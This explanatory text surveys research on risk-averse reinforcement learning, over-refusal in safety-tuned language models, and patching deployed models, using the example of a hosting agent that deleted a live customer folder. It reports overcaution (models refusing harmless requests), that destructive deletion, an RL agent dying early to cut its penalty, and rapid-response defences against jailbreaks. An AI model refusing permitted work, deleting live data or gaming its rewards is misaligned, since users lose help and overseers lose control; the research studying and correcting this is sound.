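At the low and middle thresholds, the agent survived longer than it did without fear, but it almost never completed the task. By comparison, methods that start from a known good policy earn about 0.77. PPO alone never reached the goal either, so fear did not cause the failure. An agent can survive a long time by staying away from everything, so its longer survival is weak evidence that it learned to handle the danger well.

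A fear penalty based on single images made the agent die sooner. It subtracted about half a point at every step, wherever the agent went. The penalty therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer safe places, and the agent could reduce its total penalty by dying early and ending the episode.

### Training for the worst outcomes

Another approach keeps the rewards the same but changes what the agent tries to maximise. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%.

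Suppose the update agent works for 100 nights. It gains $300 on 95 of them and loses $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $10,000 on the other five. On average it gains $85 a night, but its CVaR for the worst 5% of nights is a loss of $4,000. A slower agent that tests every update on a copy first gains $50 on 95 nights and loses $200 on five. Its average gain is $37.50 a night, and its CVaR is a loss of $200. A company would choose the first agent if it cared only about the average, or the slower one if it cared only about CVaR.

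CVaR depends only on the worst share of outcomes. If the slow agent became so hesitant that it gained only $1 on each of its good nights, its CVaR would still be −$200. An agent trained on CVaR alone can therefore become much too cautious on ordinary nights without lowering its score.

### Blindness to success

Training on the worst outcomes can also stop an agent from learning how to avoid them. The standard method runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy using only the worst share of them. With a batch of 400 and a share of 5%, it uses 20 episodes and discards 380, including any in which the agent found a safe way to succeed. Greenberg et al. (2022) call this *blindness to success* in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

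They demonstrate it in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to 32 in total. The short path crosses a zone where, in one in five episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard. The short path is better on average, but the long path has the better CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes.

During training, the standard agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 20. In most batches, the worst 20 were all episodes in which the agent met neither the guard nor the target and scored −32. Since they all had the same score, they gave the agent no information about which actions were better, and it stopped learning. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of all episodes share the lowest score, the agent has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping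 this trap within a million training steps.

Their solution has two parts. The program first trains the agent on all its episodes, then gradually narrows the selection to the worst 5%. It also makes difficult conditions more common, for example by putting the guard in the maze more often, so that the agent can learn which actions work when it is unlucky. With only the gradual narrowing, the agent learned to take the short path. With only the harder conditions, it still failed to learn from its successes. With both, it learned to take the long path.

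Another test resembles the hosting company's work. An agent decides how many servers to run for user requests, which occasionally surge. An agent trained on the average result normally ran four servers and responded slowly during surges. The standard CVaR agent ran eight servers all the time. The new method normally ran five and added more during surges, which avoided the cost of always running eight.

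In a driving test, the agent followed a car that occasionally braked hard. The new method cut the average penalty on the worst 1% of drives by 28% compared with the other two agents. The standard CVaR agent kept too far back, yet it did worse on those drives than the agent trained on averages. The new method requires some control over the training conditions, so someone has to know in advance which ones might be dangerous.

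### Estimating losses beyond those observed

Even an agent that avoids this trap has few severe outcomes to learn from. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) points out that only four of 2,000 outcomes fall in the worst 0.2%. One unusually large loss can greatly change the average of those four.

*Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics that uses moderately large losses to estimate how bad the rarest ones could be. For many kinds of data, the losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If a loss exceeds u, the chance that it does so by more than y is

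(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excess losses, and ξ sets how quickly very large losses become rarer. The higher ξ is, the more likely extreme losses are. After estimating both numbers from the losses above u, the agent can calculate

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where s is the share of outcomes above u divided by the share whose average it wants to know. In this formula, CVaR is positive when the agent loses money.

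Suppose 100 of 2,000 nights cost the hosting company more than $1,000, and it wants to know the average loss on the worst 0.1% of nights. Then s is 5% divided by 0.1%, or 50. If σ is $1,000, the answer depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Average loss on the worst 0.1% of nights |
|---|---|
| 0 | about $5,900 |
| 0.2 | about $9,700 |
| 0.4 | about $18,400 |

(At ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ(1 + ln s).) By a standard approximation, an estimate of ξ = 0.2 from 100 excess losses has a standard error of about 0.12, so the data would be compatible with every row of the table. With only ten excess losses, the standard error would be almost 0.4.

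Davar and colleagues used these estimates to train agents. In simulations where the best policy was known, their method came closer to it than averaging the worst observed losses did, and the advantage was largest when extreme losses were most likely. But the method needs a separate estimate for every adjustable number in the policy, which was practical for their policies, with only one such number, but not for a neural network.

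Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed this obstacle by holding the threshold fixed during each training step, which lets ordinary neural-network training adjust all the weights at once. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program goes back to averaging the worst observed losses.

One test of the method used an agent that has sold a financial option. If a share price that starts at 100 ends above 140, the agent must pay the difference, so it trades shares over 63 days to limit its loss. Two networks were trained to reduce the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, one using the fitted curve and the other using the observed losses. On 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths, each made an average profit of 1.31. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, the average loss was 10.03 with the fitted curve and 17.49 without it,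 and the largest loss was 84 with the curve and 114 without it.

The agent was therefore better protected in extreme markets, with no visible drop in performance in ordinary ones. However, CVaR measured during training ended up about the same for both networks, and the researchers warn that the results on extreme paths do not show an equal reduction in overall risk.

In other tasks, better protection did reduce reward. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots that had a 5% chance of a penalty whenever they broke a limit. With their method, a cheetah robot broke its speed limit 3% of the time, compared with 17% to 41% with three other risk-averse methods, and earned nearly as much reward as with the best of them. A walking robot leaned past its limit 3% of the time, compared with 15%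 to 20%, but earned less reward than with any of the other methods.

A curve fitted to a few bad outcomes can help estimate how much worse the same kind of loss might get, but it can't predict a kind of failure that is missing from the data. The hosting company can learn little about the risk of deleting a customer's database from slow updates and short outages, because they have different causes. One severe mistake is also not enough to fit a curve. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's program needs at least two losses above the threshold, and even their smallest training set had 50,000 price paths, about 50 of them in the worst 0.1%.

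A good fit is weak evidence when there are few losses, because many curves will pass the test. The formula Pérez Mendoza and Godin use to estimate ξ also can't give a value of 0.5 or more. If extreme losses were more common than that allows, the agent would underestimate them.

### Learning from one bit

These methods require someone to choose the size of a penalty or the share of outcomes that counts as worst. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses only the fact that a failure happened and ended the episode. It uses contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns to reach places without a hand-designed reward. After each run, the method picks a place the robot reached and treats it as though it had been the goal, so the robot gradually learns which actions lead where.

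The usual version of this method overrates actions that lead to a fall. Suppose one action takes the robot towards a goal and is followed by 500 safe steps, while another takes it to the same places but is followed by a fall after ten. The method learns only from the places the robot reached before falling, and it gives both runs the same total weight. Li and colleagues calculate how much of the future each run should count for, which they call its *survival mass*:

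1 − γ^L,

where L is the number of steps before the failure and γ, here 0.99, reduces the weight of later steps. The survival mass is about 0.99 for the long run and 0.10 for the short one. The usual method treats both as 1, so it overrates the short run about tenfold.

Safe-CRL weights each training example by its survival mass. A small additional network predicts the survival mass for each possible action, and the robot adds the logarithm of this prediction to the action's score. In the theory, an action's value is its survival mass multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal among surviving futures. This formula therefore determines the strength of the correction, whereas with intrinsic fear someone has to choose λ.

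The researchers tested Safe-CRL on 12 simulated tasks with up to 1,000 steps per episode and ran each task five times. They compared it with Scaling-CRL, the same method without the corrections. In the table, the first figure is for Scaling-CRL and the second for Safe-CRL.

| Task | Steps survived | Steps spent at the goal | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 422 → 911 | 277 → 684 | 87% → 81% |
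| Four-legged robot, large maze | 300 → 768 | 122 → 371 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid robot, open ground | 146 → 386 | 22 → 266 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid robot, large course with pitfalls | 112 → 647 | 8 → 474 | 31% → 67% |

Safe-CRL increased average survival and time at the goal in all 12 tasks, although some gains were small. The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal rose in seven tasks and fell in five, all with the four-legged robot. With the older method, the humanoid fell so early that it had to survive longer to reach more goals. The four-legged robot already reached many goals but often fell soon afterwards, and with Safe-CRL it stayed up much longer but reached the goal less often. Li and colleagues argue that the robots did not become safer simply by giving up on goals, because they spent more time at the goal. But if a task only requires touching the goal once, the older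 method was better in those five cases.

When the researchers made the survival term five times as strong, the robots generally survived even longer, but the effect on reaching goals varied between tasks.

Safe-CRL learns from many simulated falls, so these results do not show that it could learn from a single one. It also treats an event as a failure only if it ends the episode. The agent that deleted shop_2023 could have carried on clearing folders, so Safe-CRL would have counted the deletion as an ordinary step.

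## Why safety training makes language models refuse harmless requests

A language model can learn to avoid harm without first causing any. Its developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each one, and fine-tune the model to imitate the refusals. Afterwards, the model often overgeneralizes and refuses harmless requests too, although nobody trained it to refuse them. Researchers call this *over-refusal*.

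### More safety examples, more refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how refusals of harmless requests increase with the amount of safety training. They took 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, and added 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions, each paired with a safe response, usually a refusal. They then fine-tuned three open models on the mixtures.

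When trained without safety examples, the main model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful, with no visible loss of general ability. But the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues guessed that the training data contained too few harmless examples like these.

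A *benign neighbour* is a harmless case that shares wording, structure or setting with a dangerous one. A *harmful variant* is a reworded version of a dangerous case that is still dangerous. The safety training also generalized too little to some harmful variants. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. The models trained on questions followed harmful instructions more often.

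### How refusal attaches to harmless words

A toy example shows how a language model can learn to refuse requests because of their harmless features. Suppose the model gives each feature of a request a weight, adds up the weights, and refuses if the total is above 0.5. One training request asks for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents. Say it has four features: it asks for steps, and it mentions a filing cabinet, documents and stealing. All the weights start at zero, and training raises them until the total is 1. Nothing in the training request shows which feature made it harmful, so all four weights rise equally, to 0.25.

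Someone now asks for the steps to retrieve documents from their own filing cabinet. This request has three of the four features and scores 0.75, so the model refuses. A request that mentions only documents scores 0.25, and the model answers it.

Training on one answered request about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet would help, because the weights of the three harmless features would then have to add up to zero, leaving stealing to account for the whole score. Training on thousands of answered requests for poems would not help, because they have none of the four features.

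### Removing the harm from a harmful request

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in real language models. They call the harmless content of a harmful training request a *refusal trigger*. To extract it, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request, then rewrite the request with only the changes needed to remove the harm. They kept the rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. The request about stealing from a filing cabinet became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely.

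GPT-4o then reworded each trigger in three steps away from the original:

- **Level 1** keeps all the same things and actions but may use different words.
- **Level 2** may drop one of them. In the example, it drops the word "legally".
- **Level 3** may drop any number of them, leaving "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 to minimise

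α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests).

The first loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the sample refusals, and the second is high when it assigns low probability to the sample answers to harmless requests. A larger α therefore puts more weight on refusing. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 (refusals only) |
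|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

At α = 0.2, refusal weakened as requests became less similar to the training request. Fear in people and animals follows a similar pattern. Changing only the words made almost no difference, but refusals became rarer when the rewording left out things and actions from the original request, so refusal depended more on the content of the requests than on their exact wording.

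Even at Level 3, the model refused more than 20 times as often as before training. Some of that increase may be a threshold shift, meaning a general increase in caution. When α was 1, the training data contained no answered requests, and the model refused nearly everything.

Xue and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2, using refusals that began with a few words of apparent agreement. At α = 0.2, it refused 66.9% of triggers and 31.7% of Level 3 rewordings. The model had already been through safety training, and before this fine-tuning it showed a weaker gradient, refusing 22.2% of triggers and 3.2% of Level 3 rewordings.

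They also compared the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a network computes while processing a request, for ordinary test requests and the most similar triggers. On average, the requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This supports their explanation, but it is only a correlation. The model was also a Llama 2 trained with α = 1, so it had seen no harmless examples to limit its refusals.

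### Training on matched harmless requests

If a model has learned to associate triggers with refusal, developers should be able to break that association by training the model to answer harmless requests made from the triggers. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca with 248 examples of such requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
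|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database coding tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

With generic examples, the model refused 99.9% of the harmless requests that look harmful and 98.6% of the harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. With matched examples, it refused 59.2% of the harmless requests and 92.0% of the harmful ones. The matched examples therefore made the model better at telling the two apart, as well as less cautious. But harmful requests succeeded almost six times as often. In a version that used reinforcement learning, their success rate rose by more percentage points, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

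Xue and colleagues' method mostly failed to bring refusals below the level before training, although they write that it did. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with the method and measured each model's refusals on five tests of harmless requests. None of the ten refusal rates was below the starting level, and only one equalled it. In the Llama 2 and reinforcement learning versions, two of ten rates were lower than before.

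When the researchers made the harmless examples from Level 2 or Level 3 rewordings instead, the model refused 54.6% and 60.3% of general requests, respectively. That is about as many as with the 22,000 generic examples, so the improvement did not come from using fewer examples. Even a small change in content removed most of the benefit. For the hosting company's agent, this suggests pairing the lost database case with a request to clear an old folder that really is unused from a nearly full disk.

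Triggers do not easily explain the mathematics result. After training with generic examples, the model refused almost all school mathematics problems, which have little in common with requests for help with a crime. Xue and colleagues suggest that words such as "drop" and "inject" are dangerous in some requests and ordinary in code, which makes them easier to disentangle. That might apply to database tasks but hardly to mathematics problems. Perhaps the model learned to answer requests written in Alpaca's style and to refuse everything else. Harmless examples made from the harmful requests would prevent that shortcut, because the harmless and harmful examples would have the same style.

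The exact percentages also depend on how the researchers counted refusals. They looked for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which could miss refusals in unusual words and wrongly include apologies followed by full answers. They also started with versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that other developers had stripped of their earlier safety training. This makes the effect of the new training easy to see, but a company's finished model has usually had much more varied training.

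### The refusal sentence and the reasons

Matched examples change the requests a model sees in training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the requests the same and changed the responses. They separated the refusal sentence that opens a typical safety response ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the reasons that follow, such as that the act is illegal or could hurt someone.

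They fine-tuned four models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, using 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. A larger language model judged whether the responses gave users what they had asked for, and its judgements agreed closely with people's. This matters here because a keyword search for apologies could miss a refusal that only gives reasons. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 on harmless requests that look harmful and, in the last column, on two sets of harmful requests.

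| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 40% | 2% and 2% |
| Refusal sentence alone | 46% | 3% and 2% |
| Reasons alone | 65% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons that never name the act | 63% | 3% and 2% |
| Reasons that name the act | 75% | 4% and 5% |

In all four models, removing the refusal sentence helped, and so did naming what was wrong. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" worked better than saying that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. The model trained on reasons alone still did not help with harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, it warned that doing so was illegal and dangerous, but it gave instructions for blowing up a balloon. Safety declined slightly, however. Mistral, another of the four models, answered none of the harmful requests in one set when trained with the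 full response, but 6% when trained on reasons alone and 8% when the reasons named the act.

Length does not explain the difference. Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a refusal sentence, and models trained on them still answered many more harmless requests than those trained on refusal sentences alone. The ranking also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models with up to 72 billion weights.

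Their next experiments suggest that the refusal sentence makes models refuse harmless requests partly because it always comes first and its wording barely changes. Moving it to the end of the response raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 40% to 56%. Replacing it with 15 differently worded refusals raised the share to 55%, still below the 65% for reasons alone. Varying the refusals did not help with Gemma, a third model.

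Even a friendly sentence caused over-refusal when every set of reasons in the training data began with it. Llama, trained on reasons that opened with "Thank you for asking!", answered only 45% of the harmless requests. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, this model thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty. The thanks had appeared only before warnings, so a model that starts with them is likely to continue with a warning.

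Kim and Kim also tested whether models link the refusal sentence to single words, using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained one version of each model per word. All versions saw the same harmful requests, but the refusal sentence was added only where the request contained that version's word. They then asked each version 50 harmless questions per word. For example, when the refusal sentence was paired with "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for "drug" stayed at 80%.

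With only 50 questions, a single drop like this could be chance. But in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and word, the version with the refusal sentence on that word answered fewer harmless questions containing it than any other version did. The sentence sometimes affected other words too. Llama answered 60% of the harmless money questions without any refusal sentences, 36% when the sentence went with "money", and 42% when it went with any of the other four words. Three quarters of the drop from 60% to 36% therefore didn't depend on pairing the sentence with "money".

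The effect also appeared without fine-tuning. With example responses in the prompt instead, Llama answered 83% of the harmless requests when the examples gave only reasons and 59% when they gave refusal sentences with reasons.

### Repetition in safety data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, attribute refusals of harmless requests more broadly to repetition in safety data. Harmful requests vary a great deal, but the refusals paired with them are nearly all alike, so a model can memorise the refusals without learning much about the requests. In three public safety datasets, between 5% and 15% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general data.

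In one experiment, models were trained on 100,000 examples each, with varying shares of safety examples. The reported rate of false refusals rose from 63% with no safety examples to 84% when they made up 40% of the data, and to 97% when they made up all of it. The starting figure is hard to interpret, because a model fine-tuned without refusals should answer most harmless prompts. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of repeated phrases, because a larger share of safety data means more harmful requests and fewer ordinary answers as well as more repetition.

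Liu and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that acts on how hidden states vary between examples. A small Llama model's score on harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its scores on harmful requests also improved. But the summary of the paper describes the term as penalizing variation concentrated in a few directions, while the formula rewards such concentration. The method may well work, but its success is weak evidence for the explanation until it is clear which version the researchers used.

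### Similarity from before the safety training

None of this explains why a model confuses some requests and not others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace the problem back to the model's earlier training. When a developer trains a model to refuse a harmful request x, the chance that it refuses another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x),

which measures how far a change in the weights that alters the response to x also alters the response to x′. In the toy model, K is simply the number of features that two requests share. The request about stealing has a K of 4 with itself and 3 with the harmless request about the filing cabinet, so the harmless one gets three quarters of the increase.

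Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones. K between the harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes was already high before safety training, which barely changed it. On this account, the model's state before safety training already made over-refusal likely.

They therefore added a stage before the safety training that adjusts part of the network so that the hidden states for 500 harmful requests and those for 250 harmless lookalikes move apart. For comparison, they also added the same 250 lookalikes, with answers, to the ordinary safety training. The figures below are for a test of 1,319 harmless requests that were not in the training data.

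| Harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 34% | 59% |
| With 250 lookalikes added | 53% | 59% |
| With the separating stage first | 71% | 85% |

In all six cases, between 91% and 95% of responses to harmful requests were safe. But the separating stage reduced Llama's general knowledge somewhat, with accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 45% to 39%.

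The added lookalikes did not improve Llama's results on this test. This seems to conflict with the success of matched examples in Xue and colleagues' experiments, but Xue and colleagues made every harmless example from a harmful one, while Lu and colleagues took theirs from a ready-made test, so they were not matched to the particular harmful requests in the training data. Lu and colleagues also mixed the lookalikes with 20,000 generic examples, so the lookalikes made up only about 1% of the total.

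Lu and colleagues also found signs of a threshold shift. During the early and middle parts of training, the chance that a small Qwen model would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10%, even though the request doesn't resemble a harmful one. The model still answered such questions.

A general increase in caution can't be the whole explanation. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined a Llama model that wrongly refused harmless requests, such as translating an alarming sentence. The model's hidden states for these requests lay among those for other requests for the same task, and no single direction separated wrongly refused requests from answered ones across all tasks. If the model had only become more suspicious along one scale of danger, the hidden states for wrongly refused requests should have shifted towards those for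 harmful requests in much the same way in every task.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

These explanations are compatible, and existing experiments show that neither the requests nor the responses are the whole cause of over-refusal. Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal by changing the responses to harmful requests, while leaving the requests and all their harmless words the same. Xue and colleagues kept the refusals and reduced over-refusal by changing the harmless examples. Neither team changed both, and they used different models and counted refusals differently.

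A better test would train six versions of one model on the same harmful requests. Three versions would also get generic harmless examples, and the other three would get the same number of matched ones. In each group, one would learn a fixed refusal sentence, one would learn hundreds of differently worded refusals, and one would learn only reasons that name the harmful act. The researchers would then test every version on the triggers, the three levels of rewording, mathematics problems and new harmful requests, using a judge that reads the whole response.

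| Main cause of over-refusal | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Harmless content in harmful requests | Matched examples reduce refusals with all three kinds of response, most of all for the triggers |
| The refusal sentence itself | Reasons alone reduce refusals even with generic examples, and matched examples add little |
| Repetition | Hundreds of different refusals work about as well as reasons alone |
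| Similarity from before training | K, measured beforehand, predicts which harmless requests the model will refuse, even among requests at the same level of rewording |

A threshold shift would show up in the mathematics problems. If a version refuses them as often as Level 3 rewordings, its refusals no longer depend on how closely a request resembles something harmful.

The first two causes probably both matter. Models trained on reasons alone still failed to answer about a third of the harmless lookalikes, and the model trained on matched examples refused well over half of the hardest ones. Combining matched examples with reasons that name the act should therefore work better than using either alone. Repetition seems to matter less, because 15 different refusals helped some models only partly and Gemma not at all. However, 15 may be too few for a fair test.

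## Correcting a deployed model after a failure

Customers still depend on the hosting company's agent while the company decides how to change it. The company soon needs a *patch*, a targeted change to a deployed system meant to correct an observed failure. But a hasty patch can leave the fault in place or stop the agent from doing work it used to do well.

### From the report to the release

The first report comes from a customer whose shop has gone offline. An engineer reads the agent's log and suspects that it deleted the shop's folder because of the folder's name. To test this, the engineer gives a copy of the agent two folders with the same contents, one called shop_2023 and the other shop_live. If the agent deletes both, the name wasn't the cause, and a patch about names wouldn't fix the problem.

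The company then writes down the intended scope of the correction. Before deleting or overwriting data, the model should check whether a running program uses it, and ask if that is still unclear. The model should clear unused data as before, and the company includes this so that whoever builds the training data knows which behaviour has to stay the same.

Next, the company needs cases on both sides of that line. The harmful variants include clinic_2022, a live photo archive called old_backup, and an order to overwrite a live database. The similar but harmless cases include unused logs on a nearly full disk and a test database that the engineers have finished with. The company should keep some kinds of case, such as all the overwriting ones, out of training and save them for testing, because an agent tested only on reworded training cases can pass without having learned anything more general.

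After training, the company compares the old and new agents on the cases it held back and on ordinary work. If the new agent does well, the company first releases it on a few servers and keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

### Turning one sentence into training data

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) automated the middle of this process in *RLVF*. Their method, C3PO, starts from one sentence of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. When such feedback is simply added to the model's prompt, the model tends to follow it in other situations too.

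One piece of feedback asked the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. C3PO trains the model on three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | write a basic queue in Python | give only the code |
| Near scope | is Python or Julia more popular for language processing? | answer as before |
| Out of scope | when did the Haitian revolution begin? | answer as before |

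GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might apply, then writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each. The out-of-scope requests come from a public collection. The model being corrected first answers all the requests without the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Each in-scope request then has an original and an improved answer.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

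L(in scope) + λ₁ × L(out of scope) + λ₂ × L(near scope).

The first loss comes from a standard method called *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. For one request, it is

−log σ( log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where y⁺ is the improved answer and y⁻ the original one. π is the probability that the new model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the old model gave to it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the improved answer twice as likely and the original one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

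The other two losses are both −log π(y), where y is the old model's answer. They rise when the new model becomes less likely to give that answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. Without these two losses, a model could do very well by no longer explaining anything to anyone, since only the first loss would count.

### Results inside and outside the scope

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. For each piece, they corrected a Mistral model using 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope requests, keeping about a fifth of the requests for testing.

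They scored each new answer against the old model's answer. A score of 1 means the new answer follows the feedback much better, and −1 means it follows it much worse. For requests the feedback applies to, they averaged these scores, so higher is better. For other requests, they averaged the absolute values of the scores, so lower is better.

| Method | Follows the feedback in scope | Changes other answers |
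|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the improved answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with old answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The prompt told the model to use the feedback only where it applied, but other answers still changed a great deal. C3PO kept about five sixths of the prompt's effect where the feedback applied and cut the change elsewhere by 70%. Asking the model to reason first also reduced the unwanted change, but it weakened the intended effect much more than C3PO did.

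DPO alone did worse than C3PO even on prompts where the lesson applied, so C3PO's two added losses did more than limit where the model applied it. Perhaps training without them damaged the model's answers in general.

The score for other answers counts random differences between two responses as well as real ones, so 0.15 may overstate how far the lesson spread. Other features of the test may make the method look better than it is. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope requests for both training and testing, and it also judged most of the answers. Real users will send requests unlike the ones GPT-4 wrote. The feedback also concerned matters such as length, tone and metaphors, where a mistake is only annoying. Models trained with C3PO followed the feedback less closely than prompted models did, which could be a poor tradeoff for a lesson about live databases. The hosting company could train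 its agent this way and still have a separate program block the deletion of any folder with open connections.

The researchers also tried a stricter way of holding behaviour fixed. They made the new model match the old model's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than training it on the old model's answers. The new model then followed the feedback much less well in the cases where the feedback applied. A company that tries too hard to stop a model from over-reacting to feedback can therefore keep it from learning the correction well.

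Later methods, which may or may not have drawn on C3PO, also pair a correction with cases where it should not apply. The matched harmless requests that Xue and colleagues used in safety training serve the same purpose as near-scope requests. The guardrail system LiSA uses reports of mistakes users have encountered, whereas C3PO uses a language model to generate cases where a lesson might go wrong. Real reports are better evidence, but a company may have only one after a severe mistake.

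### One observed attack, a thousand imitations

People sometimes cause a failure on purpose with a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting harmful information out of a model that has learned to refuse requests for it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that no defence stops every jailbreak, so they measured how well a company could block a whole type of attack after seeing a single example.

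Their strongest method uses an input classifier, which checks each request before it reaches the model and can block it. When an attack succeeds, a language model writes imitations that use the same technique for other harmful goals. The researchers then retrain the classifier on up to 1,000 imitations of each type of attack, together with harmless requests.

They tested this on six types of attack and three language models. With one observed example per type, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered variants that the classifier had not trained on, it fell by a factor of more than 15. If 480 in every 1,000 attacks had worked before, about 2 in every 1,000 would still work for the same types, and about 32 for the altered variants.

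On average across both tests, 12% of attacks still succeeded when the researchers repeated the observed attack, compared with 1.3% when they used 1,000 imitations per type. A single attack, like a single accident, doesn't show which of its features matter. The imitations vary the goal but keep the technique, so training on them should make the classifier rely more on the technique.

Another method had a language model write text patterns that match the observed attacks. These patterns also cut attacks of the same types more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered variants. They matched only the form of the attacks, much as banning the delete command after an accident blocks that command but not other ways of causing the same damage.

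Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the old refusal rate on harmless requests, so that a threshold shift alone could not explain any improvement. In the test, refusals rose only slightly, while successful attacks became much rarer.

However, the harmless requests used in training and testing all came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers point out that the original classifier had probably never trained on WildChat, so the retrained one may have done well partly because it had learned what WildChat requests look like. It might refuse harmless requests from other sources more often.

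Who gets refused can also change while the refusal rate stays the same. Suppose the old classifier blocks ten of 1,000 harmless requests, scattered across many subjects. The new one also blocks ten, but all ten come from people who write in an unusual format that attackers also use. If only ten of the 1,000 requests are in that format, the new classifier has blocked every one of them, yet the overall rate is unchanged. Only a test made up of harmless requests that resemble attacks would reveal this.

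Rapid response also starts only after a first attack has succeeded, and it works only if the company notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can detect harmful responses after sending them. They caution that rapid response may not be enough on its own when a single response could directly cause substantial harm. In those cases, the company needs a restriction in place before the first failure.

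### Small patches that a company can remove

A company whose customers run their own copies of a model can't easily retrain and replace them all. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, November 2025) proposes sending customers a short learned prefix instead. The prefix is 50 lists of numbers, chosen by training, that go in front of every input and work like a written instruction. The model's weights don't change, so a customer can remove the prefix if it causes trouble. For a version of Llama 2, the prefix takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

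The researchers first train the prefix to make the model imitate a safer one. They then use DPO, with the safer model's answer as the preferred response and the original model's answer as the rejected one. They keep only pairs in which the safer model's answer is acceptable and clearly safer than the original model's.

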